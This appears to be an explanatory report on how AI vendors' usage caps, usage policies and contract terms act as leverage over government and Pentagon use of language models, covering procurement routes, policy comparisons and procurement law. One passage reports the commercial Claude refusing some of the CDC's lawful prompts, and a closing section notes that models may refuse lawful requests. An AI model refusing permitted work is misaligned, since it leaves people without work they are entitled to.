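# Vendor usage caps and terms of service as leverage over government AI use

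## How governments buy access to commercial AI models

Defense and intelligence agencies rent much of the artificial intelligence they use. Their large language models (programs that read and write text and can carry out tasks on a computer) come mostly from companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which developed them for the general market. Each company requires customers to accept a price, a limit on how much they may use, and a list of forbidden uses. Government customers must also accept such conditions, though theirs may be looser than those for businesses.

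Some people see a vendor's usage rules as a restraint on the state: if the vendor forbids mass surveillance, an agency that relies on its model faces one more obstacle, whatever the law allows. Others think the rules endanger the agency's work, because no military should depend on a tool whose supplier can change the terms or withdraw. Both views can be right about the same contract. But the rules don't restrain an agency if nobody can enforce them, and they pose little danger to its work if it can quickly replace the supplier.

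A good deal depends on plumbing: who runs the computers that the model sits on, and who signed a contract with whom.

### From the analyst to the model

If an analyst at the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, or Department of War under a September 2025 executive order) wants a summary of several hundred field reports, the route of the request depends on how secret the reports are. The Pentagon grades cloud computing environments by "Impact Level", or IL. IL5 is the highest grade for sensitive but unclassified data, and IL7, the strictest grade, covers top secret material, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). IL6 covers information up to the secret level, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

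For unclassified reports, the analyst logs on to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's department-wide portal to commercial models. The portal launched in December 2025 and had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). Google's Gemini was the first model there. eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers* traces the portal to a $200 million contract between the Pentagon and Google Cloud, so the company that trained the model can raise any objections directly with its customer.

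Secret reports pass through more intermediaries. The best-documented example is the arrangement Anthropic and Palantir announced in November 2024, which brought Anthropic's model Claude onto classified networks. Palantir is an integrator, a contractor that builds a vendor's model into a system it supplies to the government. The analyst types the request into an application on Palantir's AI Platform, and Palantir's software passes it to Claude through SageMaker, an Amazon service for running models. This all happens inside Palantir's IL6 environment, with support from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The summary comes back the same way, and Anthropic does not see the exchange.

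The Pentagon has a contract with the integrator, Palantir, which has separate arrangements with Anthropic and AWS. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August, states that the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, through partner platforms since March 2025. According to the order, those partners had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. A Pentagon memorandum in the same case likewise places the terms of service in Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". The Pentagon may therefore never have signed the rules Anthropic wrote for its conduct. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far Palantir required the Pentagon to follow the same policy, because the companies announced their partnership without disclosing terms.

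Anthropic signed its own contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, for two years and up to $200 million, and OpenAI, Google and xAI got similar ones. But Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes the work under that agreement as choosing uses and, eventually, designing a prototype. Claude reached the classified networks through the contractors. Elsewhere in government, purchases may also involve a reseller. For example, a federal agency can buy Gemini from Carahsoft under Carahsoft's standing contract with the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing office.

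In May 2026 the Pentagon widened its choice of suppliers for classified work, at least on paper. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies that agreed to deploy their products at IL6 and IL7 "for lawful operational use". They include OpenAI and Google, which develop models; Microsoft and AWS, which are there largely for the computing infrastructure; and NVIDIA, which is best known for chips. DefenseScoop could not establish which of the eight already had authorization to operate on those networks.

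### What it takes to install a model

Authorization is slow. Anthropic's facility security clearance took 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and Claude needed separate approval for cloud use at IL4 and IL5, which came in June 2025. Models were also added gradually to GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal. In December 2025 officials promised that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon join Gemini there. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok went live on August 31, 2026. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) says ChatGPT's arrival followed months of security testing. Claude did not go live with them because Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a dispute over the company's usage policy.

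For classified work, the vendor delivers a deployed model, a fixed copy that runs on the customer's or a cloud provider's systems. To change it, the vendor has to train a new model, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon test before it replaces the old one. Ordinary commercial customers instead get a running service, with safeguards that let the vendor spot harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene.

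The same model may also reach an agency through more than one cloud. Palantir's *Supported LLMs*, a catalogue of the models on its platform, lists two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models at IL4 and IL5 through both Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Palantir offers models from many developers and lets customers connect their own. An integrator can therefore make an agency less dependent on any one vendor, though the agency probably becomes more dependent on the integrator.

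### Tokens, caps and usage policies

Vendors meter use in tokens. A token is a unit of text, roughly a short word or part of one, and vendors count tokens in both the user's prompt (input) and the model's reply (output). Databricks, a data and AI company, caps input and output tokens per minute separately. The analyst's several hundred reports all count as input, so a request for a one-page summary can use up a large allowance.

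A usage cap, or quota, limits how much a customer may use in a given period. Caps can apply at several levels at once. Palantir's *LLM capacity management* describes these levels for the company's platform in general, though classified systems may differ. Cloud and model providers limit how much each account can use. Palantir sets a ceiling for each customer on each model, and the customer's administrators divide that ceiling among projects and users. If the ceiling is 4 million tokens a minute and an administrator allots one user 25% of it, that user can use 1 million tokens a minute. Palantir keeps a fifth of the capacity free for people who are waiting for an answer, so that bulk jobs cannot use all of it, and administrators can reserve up to half of a model's capacity for critical work.

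Palantir attributes over 99% of failed requests in the past year to the ceilings on customers and projects. So an analyst who gets an error message has most likely hit a limit that Palantir or the agency set, and the model's developer may know nothing about it. (Palantir adds that its own ceilings follow from those of the providers, which muddies the question of who is really responsible.)

A usage policy lists the uses a vendor permits and forbids, and the customer accepts it by contract. Anthropic allowed government customers to analyze lawfully collected foreign intelligence, which its civilian policy would not permit, but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy "a purely contractual limit" on the Pentagon's work, since Anthropic cannot enforce it technologically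 or see directly how the Pentagon uses the model.

### Three levers

A vendor can press on a government customer through rules about purpose, through limits on quantity or price, and by withdrawing the service.

Of these, only rules about purpose distinguish one use from another. An agency that reaches its usage cap loses the tool for travel forms as well as for targeting analysis. A vendor that wanted to use a cap to stop a single objectionable program would have to know which account the program ran on, or else slow down much unrelated work. Price also affects all uses alike, and it acts more slowly. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s GSA seals major Google contract offering Gemini AI to agencies* reported that GSA obtained Gemini for federal agencies at $0.47 per agency through 2026. An agency that has rebuilt its routines around Gemini by the time this nearly free price expires will negotiate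 the next one from a weaker position than it had at the start.

Withdrawal is the most drastic of the three, and the possibility of it strengthens the other two. A vendor can end a contract or decline to renew one. If an agency has already deployed a model, the vendor can withhold the next version, which does more harm the faster the technology improves. Governments can also cut off access, which disrupts an employee's work just as a vendor's withdrawal would. In February 2026, GSA announced that its own portal would suspend Claude on the same day that President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it.

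In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) classify suppliers' leverage differently, grouping suspension, repricing and delay as "withdrawal leverage", alongside restrictions on use. Their paper is conceptual and proposes a design in which the state owns the software that routes requests and enforces limits, so that it can swap models. They add that suppliers can alter a model's behavior through updates, that a customer may be unable to find out why a model refused a request, and that institutions gradually adjust their expectations to whatever the product does well. The last point seems right but would be very hard to measure. Updates are less of a concern for a deployed model, which stays the same until someone replaces it. Grouping repricing with suspension is a mistake, because an agency with enough money can overcome a high price but not a supplier's refusal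 to provide the model.

### Two tests

A vendor's rule works as a check on a government customer if:

- the rule forbids the use;
- the vendor learns of the use;
- the vendor can act on what it learns;
- the customer cannot cheaply replace the vendor.

A vendor has leverage only if all four conditions hold. A strict ban fails if the vendor can't detect breaches. Even a vendor that detects every breach has no leverage over a customer with three other suppliers available. The last condition depends on switching cost, which is the money, time and capability a customer loses by replacing one vendor with another.

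An agency's lawyer who reads a ban in a vendor's contract may stop a program that the vendor would never have heard about. This probably happens, though it would leave little trace. But it restrains only an agency that is willing to accept restraint. For anyone who looks to vendors as a safeguard, the case that matters is the harder one, where an agency wants to go ahead despite the ban.

Dependence is an operational vulnerability if a restriction or interruption can impair a lawful task before a substitute is ready. Wei and Shu similarly ask whether a mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws or fails certification. The answer usually depends on timing. A week without a model is a nuisance to someone drafting a budget memo but could be serious for someone tracking missiles.

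A supplier's default settings can get in the way of lawful government work even when nobody intends harm. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners on a fix, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the limits malicious or even negligent. A supplier can also fall behind. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, made this point to reporters in September 2026. He said that, apart from any dispute, it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

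When an agency would find it hard to switch vendors, it has more reason to follow a vendor's usage rules, but an interruption in service would also do more harm. Signing up several suppliers therefore reduces both the vendor's leverage and the agency's vulnerability. A vendor can enforce its rules only if it can see how the agency uses its model, but even without that knowledge it can disrupt the agency's work by refusing to supply the next version. An agency may thus come to depend on a vendor without being restrained by its rules.

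Both tests can come out positive on the same event, as when a vendor stops a lawful use that its terms forbid. People who think the program is wrong will call this a check, while the officials who ordered it will call it a supply failure. Facts about contracts or computers cannot settle that disagreement.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A published usage policy shows whether a vendor forbids a use, but it may not be conclusive for government customers, because the vendor can relax it in an addendum. Contract clauses and procurement law show whether the vendor has a right to act, and against whom. Technical facts about a deployed model can settle whether the vendor is able to act before the contract or the law is considered, since a company that cannot see prompts or alter the model has few ways to respond to misuse. Usage and price records show how heavily an agency relies on a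 model and where caps limit its use. They are weaker evidence of whether the work suffered, because some users will have gone back to doing it by hand.

Past cut-offs show that providers sometimes act, but they are a skewed sample because cases in which the customer quietly backed down never made the news. Court records contain sworn statements and internal emails that neither side would have chosen to publish. These records are not equally reliable, since Anthropic wrote its complaint to argue its case, whereas the judge identified the undisputed facts in the August 2026 order.

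The replacement of a vendor provides the closest thing to a direct measurement of switching cost, but accounts of it come partly from officials with a stake in its success. Michael, for example, said that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the change had "been great". Theory can predict what bargain a vendor and a government ought to strike given each side's alternatives, but it cannot establish what those alternatives were.

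## What published usage policies forbid and permit

The large vendors publish their usage policies, at least those for ordinary customers. Most of each policy covers problems in the general market, such as fraud, child abuse and erotic chatbots. The passages relevant to a defense or intelligence agency would fit on a page or two.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on November 20. xAI's policy, published under the company name SpaceXSI (2026), dates from August. The cloud companies' policies are older. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December, AWS (2025) updated its Responsible AI Policy in January, and Microsoft issued version 2.0 of its code of conduct for AI services in April 2025.

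Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* covers a model that anyone can download and run out of Meta's sight. Its military clause matches the one Meta wrote for Llama 3, and the cyber wording in the table comes from that earlier policy. (Meta also sells access to models on its own servers, under terms that incorporate a separate policy, as ConductAtlas recorded in August 2026.)

| Vendor | Date of text | Weapons | Surveillance and intelligence | Cyber operations |
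|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nov. 2026 | No use to "develop, produce, modify, design, or test weapons" | No use to "target or track a person or their property without that person's consent" | No access or attacks "without authorization of the system owner" |
| OpenAI | Nov. 2026 | No "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons" | No "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval" | No "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property" |
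| Google | Dec. 2024 | Weapons not named; no "violence or the incitement of violence" | No content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent" | No "spam, phishing, or malware" |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | Weapons not named; no use that can "inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society" | No "unlawful tracking, surveillance, stalking, or harassment"; no "persistent tracking" without "valid consent" | No support for "unlawful active attacks or malware campaigns" |
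| AWS | Jan. 2025 | No "lethal function in a weapon without human authorization or control" | No "unlawful tracking, monitoring, and identification" | Hacking not named in this policy |
| Meta | April 2025 (release of Llama 4) | No "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" | No "espionage" | No "malicious code, malware, computer viruses" (Llama 3 policy) |
| SpaceXSI | Aug. 2026 | No "bioweapons, chemical weapons, or weapons of mass destruction" | No "espionage"; no violating "a person's privacy" | No "hacking" |

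### Weapons and hacking

Anthropic and OpenAI both explicitly ban work on conventional weapons. Anthropic's ban is more detailed and extends to software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" and to mounting weapons on drones. Read literally, OpenAI's ban on "procurement" would forbid a supply officer from using ChatGPT to draft an order for rifles.

AWS forbids much less. A customer breaks its rule only if a weapon performs a lethal function "without human authorization or control". An officer who switches on a weapon that then picks its own targets has arguably authorized what follows, and the "or" may mean that authorization alone satisfies the rule.

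Google's and Microsoft's usage policies do not mention weapons, but each has a general ban that could cover them. Google bans facilitating violence, and Microsoft bans any use that can inflict harm. An army cannot fight without violence and harm, yet both companies have agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Either the bans have a narrower meaning when the Pentagon is the customer, or the contract overrides them. SpaceXSI's ban on critically harming human life raises the same problem.

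Anthropic forbids hacking a system without its owner's permission, so an ordinary Claude customer may not use Claude to break into a foreign ministry's network, even if a president has authorized the operation. Microsoft prohibits only support for "unlawful" attacks, which leaves room for an operation that US law permits.

The rules on surveillance show the same contrast, which matters more to a government customer than a policy's length or strictness. A ban on *unlawful* tracking forbids only what the law already forbids, though it does give the vendor useful grounds to act if the agency breaks the law. Otherwise it comes close to an "any lawful use" contract term, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, regardless of the vendor's usage policy.

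An agency may have to follow two vendors' usage policies at once. AWS applies its policy to other companies' models on its service, and Anthropic applies its own to customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider, so anyone who runs Claude on Amazon's cloud accepts both. Google also holds its cloud customers to its general policy, according to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* (2025). Where two policies differ, the agency must follow the stricter one unless the vendor that wrote it has made an exception.

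### One search under seven policies

Suppose a federal agency has bought phone location records from a data broker, a company that collects such records from apps and resells them. The phones belong to people living in the United States. An analyst at the agency asks a model which phones were near a certain building on a Tuesday evening and where those phones usually are overnight. Agencies have argued that they need no warrant for data that anyone can buy, but civil liberties groups dispute this. In this example, the agency's lawyers have approved the search.

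Anthropic's published policy rules this out because it forbids tracking people's "physical location" without consent, including "through analysis of previously collected data". It does allow "aggregated or anonymized analysis", and brokers often sell location files with device numbers in place of names. But a phone's overnight location usually reveals its owner, and Anthropic separately bans identifying anonymous people in order to surveil them. The analyst could probably ask only how many phones were near the building.

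Google also bans tracking without consent, but does not define consent. The broker might reply that every phone's owner consented by accepting the terms of a weather app. Microsoft requires "valid consent", which is little clearer, and only for surveillance that is "ongoing", "persistent" or close to real time. A single question about one past evening seems to be none of these, though working out where each phone spends the night takes weeks of records on its owner. Microsoft's other rule covers "unlawful" tracking, but the agency's lawyers have already said that the search is lawful.

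AWS would apparently allow the search, since its general policy bans only "unlawful" tracking. But in its documentation for Nova Act, an Amazon product that carries out tasks in a web browser, AWS tells customers not to use it for "surveillance", without defining the term or limiting it to unlawful surveillance. The same analyst might therefore comply with the rules for one Amazon product and break them for another.

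SpaceXSI's policy lists privacy violations and "espionage" under a general instruction to comply with the law, so it probably permits a lawful search. Under Llama's policy, the answer depends on who the user is. The ban on "military" use covers an Army intelligence analyst whatever the task, but not an FBI analyst. The ban on "espionage" would cover the FBI analyst only if the term includes watching a country's own residents, which it usually doesn't.

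OpenAI must approve any national security or law enforcement use. Its principles for national security partnerships rule out mass domestic surveillance, which it describes as "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring", along with some specific abuses such as retaliating against people for exercising their rights. An agency that limited a search to one building and one evening could argue that its lawyers had authorized the search and that those limits constrained it. OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for "mass", so an analyst could not measure whether the search qualifies. If the building is a mosque, the results reveal people's religion, but OpenAI objects to that inference only if the agency uses it to disadvantage them.

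Anthropic's special terms for the Pentagon replace its detailed public rule with a ban on "mass surveillance of Americans", and the clear answer disappears. Say the search returns 40 phones from a file that covers millions of people. Someone who counts the people whose movements the model went through would call this mass surveillance, while someone who counts the people it picked out would not. Nor is it obvious whether "Americans" includes residents who are not citizens. (OpenAI's principles do cover everyone within a government's jurisdiction.)

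Anthropic's reason for wanting a limit beyond the law applies well here. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company believes that AI allows surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". When a search of this kind took a team of analysts several weeks, the labor limited how often an agency would do it.

### How the rules have changed

Until January 2024, OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses outright. It then deleted those words, partly so it could discuss cybersecurity tools for protecting critical infrastructure, according to *OpenAI Drops Ban on Using AI for National Security Purposes* from Sumability, a site that summarizes news. The article also reports that OpenAI dropped its ban on weapons development. If so, OpenAI must have restored the ban later, because its *Usage policies* (2025) forbid developing, procuring or using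 weapons, in the same words as the current text.

OpenAI's own changelog gives no hint of any of this. Its entry for January 2024 mentions only clearer policies and "more service-specific guidance".

In 2023, OpenAI's policy banned military use, at least on paper. OpenAI has since replaced the ban with an approval requirement. By October 2025, according to ConductAtlas's summary of that version, customers needed OpenAI's approval for national security and intelligence uses. OpenAI added law enforcement uses in November 2026.

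Meta has allowed some military use of Llama without removing the ban from its published policy. In November 2024 the company announced that US agencies working on defense and national security could use Llama, as could contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. When Llama 4 came out five months later, its policy still banned "military, warfare" uses, even though the Pentagon may use the model.

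In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a list of applications it had promised not to pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It had made the promise in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage. The list covered what Google itself would build and sell, and customers had never agreed to it. Google left its Prohibited Use Policy unchanged. But the public lost a reason to expect Google to turn down weapons contracts, which may have mattered more than any clause about what customers do after they sign.

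Anthropic's public usage policy has become more specific, but it already banned weapons development before the November 2026 revision. ConductAtlas had catalogued the earlier ban in its *Universal Prohibition on Weapons Development*, although its machine-written summary of the revision describes provisions on weapons development as new. Under the revision, the policy does not "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry", so a missile manufacturer may use Claude for its payroll.

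Vendors have mostly stopped excluding the military as a customer. They have kept more of their rules on particular uses, and lengthened some, but government customers can often negotiate those rules.

### Exceptions for governments

For "certain governmental customers", Anthropic reserves the right to "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities". The only condition is that Anthropic judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon's platform partners allowed offensive cyber operations, "certain intelligence collection" and the analysis of foreign intelligence. These terms let an intelligence agency do much of what the public policy forbids.

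Anthropic kept a ban on lethal autonomous warfare, but accounts of it vary. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* describes it as covering "fully autonomous weapons". The word "fully" could matter a good deal, because the ban might or might not cover a drone that finds and attacks targets on its own but that a human can call off.

OpenAI grants exceptions case by case. They may require written terms, and they apply only to the partner, use and conditions that the company has approved. Its principles permit much more than the public ban on weapons suggests. OpenAI does not categorically exclude intelligence operations, offensive military operations or targeting, although it promises "heightened scrutiny" for systems that automate substantial parts of targeting. It requires "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, but this "does not require a human decision on every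 discrete system action". Humans must make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the constraints on use. On one reading, a commander could approve an hour of attacks on armored vehicles in a certain valley and let the system decide each shot.

That is hard to reconcile with the company's shorter statements. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), which extends the principles to its existing Pentagon work, lists a contractual ban on using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" and describes the ban as consistent with the principles. The two are consistent only if a weapon stops being autonomous once a human has set its limits, or if the Pentagon contract is stricter than the principles require.

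OpenAI expects its decisions to accumulate as precedent, "like a common law system". It promises to share what it learns "with the company" and to announce any resulting changes to the principles. Outsiders will therefore see the changes but not the decisions behind them, whereas courts publish their judgments.

Other vendors build exceptions into the rules themselves. Microsoft forbids customers to infer sensitive information about people without their consent, but exempts lawful use by law enforcement and other government bodies where the judiciary is "fair and independent". It also bans facial recognition by any "state or local police department in the United States". That ban doesn't cover the FBI or any other federal agency, though some of Microsoft's general limits on biometric identification do. Google may waive any of its rules where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the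 harm. Most governments believe that most of what they do meets this test, so how far the rules restrict them depends on how readily Google agrees.

AWS's policy has no exception for governments and hardly needs one, because its rules already leave much to the law. SpaceXSI mentions "official written consent", but only for customers who want to bypass its technical safeguards.

### The dispute with law enforcement in 2025

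These differences caused trouble well before Anthropic's public fight with the Pentagon. In September 2025 the news site Semafor reported that Anthropic had declined requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies because it would not exempt them from its limits on surveillance. The limits affected the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Unnamed senior officials suspected Anthropic of enforcing its policy selectively for political reasons and of keeping the wording vague so it could interpret the rules broadly.

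The complaint about wording had some merit, since "domestic surveillance" can mean anything from a wiretap to reading public posts. Anthropic's current policy is easier to apply, though an agency may well think it too strict. It forbids "predictive policing" and "monitoring in law enforcement investigations," as well as using Claude to "make or suggest" decisions to investigate, charge or arrest. Police may still use Claude for legal research.

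The charge of political bias is harder to assess because it came from anonymous officials with an interest in the outcome, and testing it would require knowing whether Anthropic would refuse similar requests from an administration it liked better.

Anthropic learned of these uses because the contractors asked, so the written ban stopped at least some of them without Anthropic having to detect anything. The episode doesn't show how many contractors went ahead without asking or bought a different model.

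### Enforcement and private terms

Researchers have studied what the policies say more than how vendors enforce them. Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Stanford CRFM, 2024) compares policies and draws on the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, for which Stanford researchers catalogued the policies of 10 leading developers. All 10 disclosed which uses they permitted, restricted and prohibited. Only three disclosed how they enforced the rules, and only two gave users any justification for enforcement decisions.

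These figures are old, and they measure disclosure rather than enforcement. A developer could have enforced its policy strictly without telling anyone, or published a good description of a process it rarely used. Stanford has continued the scoring, and Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* scores Meta item by item, for example on whether it reveals how it acquires training data. These scores also reward openness, so a company can score well by disclosing a weak rule.

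Vendors have said more about enforcement since then. AWS automatically checks for abuse of some of its models, with "no human review of, or access to, user inputs or model outputs", according to its *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. Google's help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a mix of automated systems and human reviewers. OpenAI lets customers appeal. AWS also requires customers to explain their intended uses on request, and a truthful answer would help it when it could not inspect a customer's traffic.

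Anthropic says it may warn a customer, or "throttle" or "limit" access, short of suspending or terminating it. A vendor can therefore use a usage cap to enforce a rule about what its model is used for, slowing down an account it suspects without closing it. This is of little use against a military customer whose prompts the vendor never sees.

The vendors' public policies don't show what any particular agency has agreed to. OpenAI published part of its 2026 Pentagon contract, which lets the department use its system "for all lawful purposes", subject to law, operational requirements and safety protocols. A reader of the company's usage policies would not have expected that phrase. More is known about Anthropic's January 2026 terms for Pentagon partners because the company sued the government and a judge described them. Vendors and agencies that are not in dispute have no comparable reason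 to disclose what they agreed.

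## Procurement law and the "any lawful use" clause

A usage policy binds a federal agency only as part of a contract, and federal law determines which contract terms are enforceable. Procurement law is more permissive about vendors' restrictions than the public dispute over military AI suggests, but it is much less permissive about the usual way of enforcing them, which is to cut off the customer.

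### Which of the vendor's terms bind an agency

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most federal purchases. Section 12.107 of its current text, *FAR Overhaul*, requires agencies to buy commercial software under "licenses customarily provided to the public", provided the licenses comply with federal law and "otherwise satisfy the Government's needs". The codified rule, *12.212 Computer software* (2026), is nearly identical. A vendor generally does not have to give the government extra rights to use its software unless both parties agree.

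An agency therefore starts with the vendor's own license terms, but the phrase about needs lets it reject them. If it decides that a license forbidding some lawful use does not meet its needs, it can ask for a different license or buy from someone else. It can't use section 12.107 to take the software on terms the vendor has refused.

The license also has to be part of the contract. Under section 12.107, the government should have only the rights in a license that is part of an addendum. *27.405-3 Commercial computer software*, another FAR section, requires software contracts outside GSA's schedules to address the government's rights of use specifically. (The schedules are standing contracts that agencies across the government can order from.) A usage policy that is only on the vendor's website and not attached to the contract is a poor basis for a claim.

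Some standard commercial terms do not bind the government even if they are in the contract. GSA (2018) added a rule on such terms to its regulations, and the current version is in Koses's *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (2026). GSA adopted the rule mainly because of the Anti-Deficiency Act, 31 U.S.C. 1341, which bars officials from committing money that Congress has not appropriated. A promise to cover a vendor's legal costs could commit an unlimited sum, so it is void, even if an employee clicked "I agree". GSA also deletes terms that put the government under state law or send disputes to a court of the vendor's choosing, and it does not allow subscriptions to renew automatically.

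GSA's list contains no general rule against restrictions on use, and a ban on tracking people does none of the things on the list. Such a ban costs the Treasury nothing, and federal law still governs any dispute.

Under GSA's terms, if a vendor revises its policy partway through a contract in a way that changes the government's rights or obligations, the revision takes effect only if both sides sign a modification. In November 2026, OpenAI added law enforcement to the uses that need its approval. A federal police agency that had bought ChatGPT on GSA terms that October would not have needed the approval until it signed new terms.

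Section 552.212-4 of GSA's rules ranks the documents within a contract in case they conflict. The schedule of supplies and services, which lists what the government is buying, comes first. The clauses on disputes, payment and unenforceable terms come second, and addenda, including the vendor's license, come third. Five more categories follow, the last of which is the specification, a detailed description of what the agency wants. If the specification calls for a tool that locates phones but the attached usage policy forbids locating phones, the policy takes precedence. The agency's requirement would take precedence if the contracting officer had written it into the schedule.

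This ranking applies to GSA's contracts, and it may be less clear which terms prevail elsewhere. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) complained in the Federal Register (2019) that the general FAR ranking "is not clear on prevailing terms". EPA later adopted a fix much like GSA's.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) does not cover some of the Pentagon's AI deals. The Pentagon made its 2025 award to OpenAI, for example, as an "other transaction", a type of agreement that Congress authorized for prototypes in 10 U.S.C. 4022. What happens in a dispute then depends on the agreement's written terms, and the two sides have published little of them.

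### When a vendor believes an agency broke its rules

The standard disputes clause, FAR 52.233-1, requires a contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" until a dispute is over. GSA's terms state more bluntly that a supplier may not "unilaterally revoke, terminate or suspend" the government's rights except as the contract allows, even if it believes the agency is in breach.

Suppose a vendor's terms forbid tracking people without their consent, and the vendor learns from a support request that a customer's analysts run phone-location searches on named people every night.

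If the customer is a private investigation firm, the vendor can act the same day. Commercial terms, including Anthropic's, commonly let a vendor slow down, suspend or close an account. The firm would have to sue to contest this, and the vendor's terms probably cap what the firm could recover. The vendor could also ask a court to order the firm to stop the searches.

If the customer is a federal agency under GSA's terms, the vendor has to keep serving the analysts while it complains, so the searches can continue throughout the dispute. The vendor first sends a written claim to the contracting officer, who works for the agency the vendor is accusing. Under the Contract Disputes Act, 41 U.S.C. chapter 71, the officer normally has 60 days to decide or to name a date for a decision. The vendor can then appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within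 12 months.

Winning might not help the vendor much. A board can declare what the contract means, but GSA's terms allow an injunction against the government only where a statute explicitly provides for one. Damages compensate for lost money, and the vendor has lost none because the agency paid for every token. The license may give the vendor a right to audit the agency's compliance at the vendor's own expense, but the remedy described in GSA's terms is an additional charge. A charge makes sense when a customer has installed too many copies of a program, but it does little for the people in the location file.

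A vendor that stops performing takes a serious risk. The agency can terminate the contract for cause and charge the vendor for the extra cost of a replacement. Agencies also consider past performance when awarding later contracts, and GSA's contracting staff must refer "serious contract improprieties or performance deficiencies" to the official who can bar a company from federal work. Courts have excused contractors from performing after grave breaches by the government, mainly failures to pay, but a vendor that is wrong about whether a breach excuses it is in default.

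The vendor still has some lawful leverage. It can refuse to sign the next contract or withhold new models that the current contract doesn't promise. Before signing, it can also negotiate a right to suspend service, because GSA's terms prohibit only suspensions that the contract does not allow. A company that intends to enforce its usage policy may find that right more useful than a longer list of prohibited uses.

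Now suppose the vendor supplied its model to an integrator, and only the integrator has a contract with the agency. This was roughly Anthropic's position with Palantir. The vendor can't normally bring a claim under the Contract Disputes Act, which covers the government's own contractors, so it would have to persuade the integrator to bring one. (In 2024 a federal appeals court did let Avue, a software company that had sold through the reseller Carahsoft, argue that its license made it a party to the government's contract. The court did not decide whether the argument was right.)

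The vendor's rights against the integrator depend on their subcontract, which may well include the ordinary commercial right to suspend service. If the vendor suspends service, the agency loses the model, and the integrator must find another because it still owes the agency a working system. A vendor without a federal contract may therefore be freer to interrupt the government's work than a vendor with one. An agency can close this gap by requiring the integrator to bind its suppliers to the same duty of continued performance. GSA tries to do this automatically, through terms that write the duty into any supplier's agreement covering the product. It is less clear whether those terms bind a developer who never agreed to them.

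The vendor might also claim that the agency infringed its copyright by exceeding the license. The Navy bought 119 licenses for a 3D viewing program through a reseller and then installed the program on more than 400,000 computers. In 2021 an appeals court held the government liable to the program's developer, Bitmanagement, which eventually received $154,400. Money is the only remedy for such a claim under 28 U.S.C. 1498(b), so Bitmanagement could not have won an injunction. An AI vendor would also have to show that its ban was a condition of the license and that copyright protects a trained model.

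### The Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum

In his AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. He also called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and made it a purchasing criterion that the newest models reach military users within 30 days of public release.

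The memorandum instructs officials and does not bind companies. The Pentagon can't rewrite a signed contract without the vendor's agreement, and a vendor can turn down a new one. But FAR 12.107 leaves the buyer to decide whether a license meets its needs, and the memorandum now decides part of that for the whole department. A license that forbids lawful military uses no longer meets the Pentagon's needs, even if a particular program office might have accepted it.

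An "any lawful use" term permits a task but doesn't guarantee that the model will perform it well, or at all. If training has left a model inclined to refuse questions about nerve agents, it will still refuse them when a chemical defense unit lawfully asks. The Pentagon needs a separate performance guarantee to change that.

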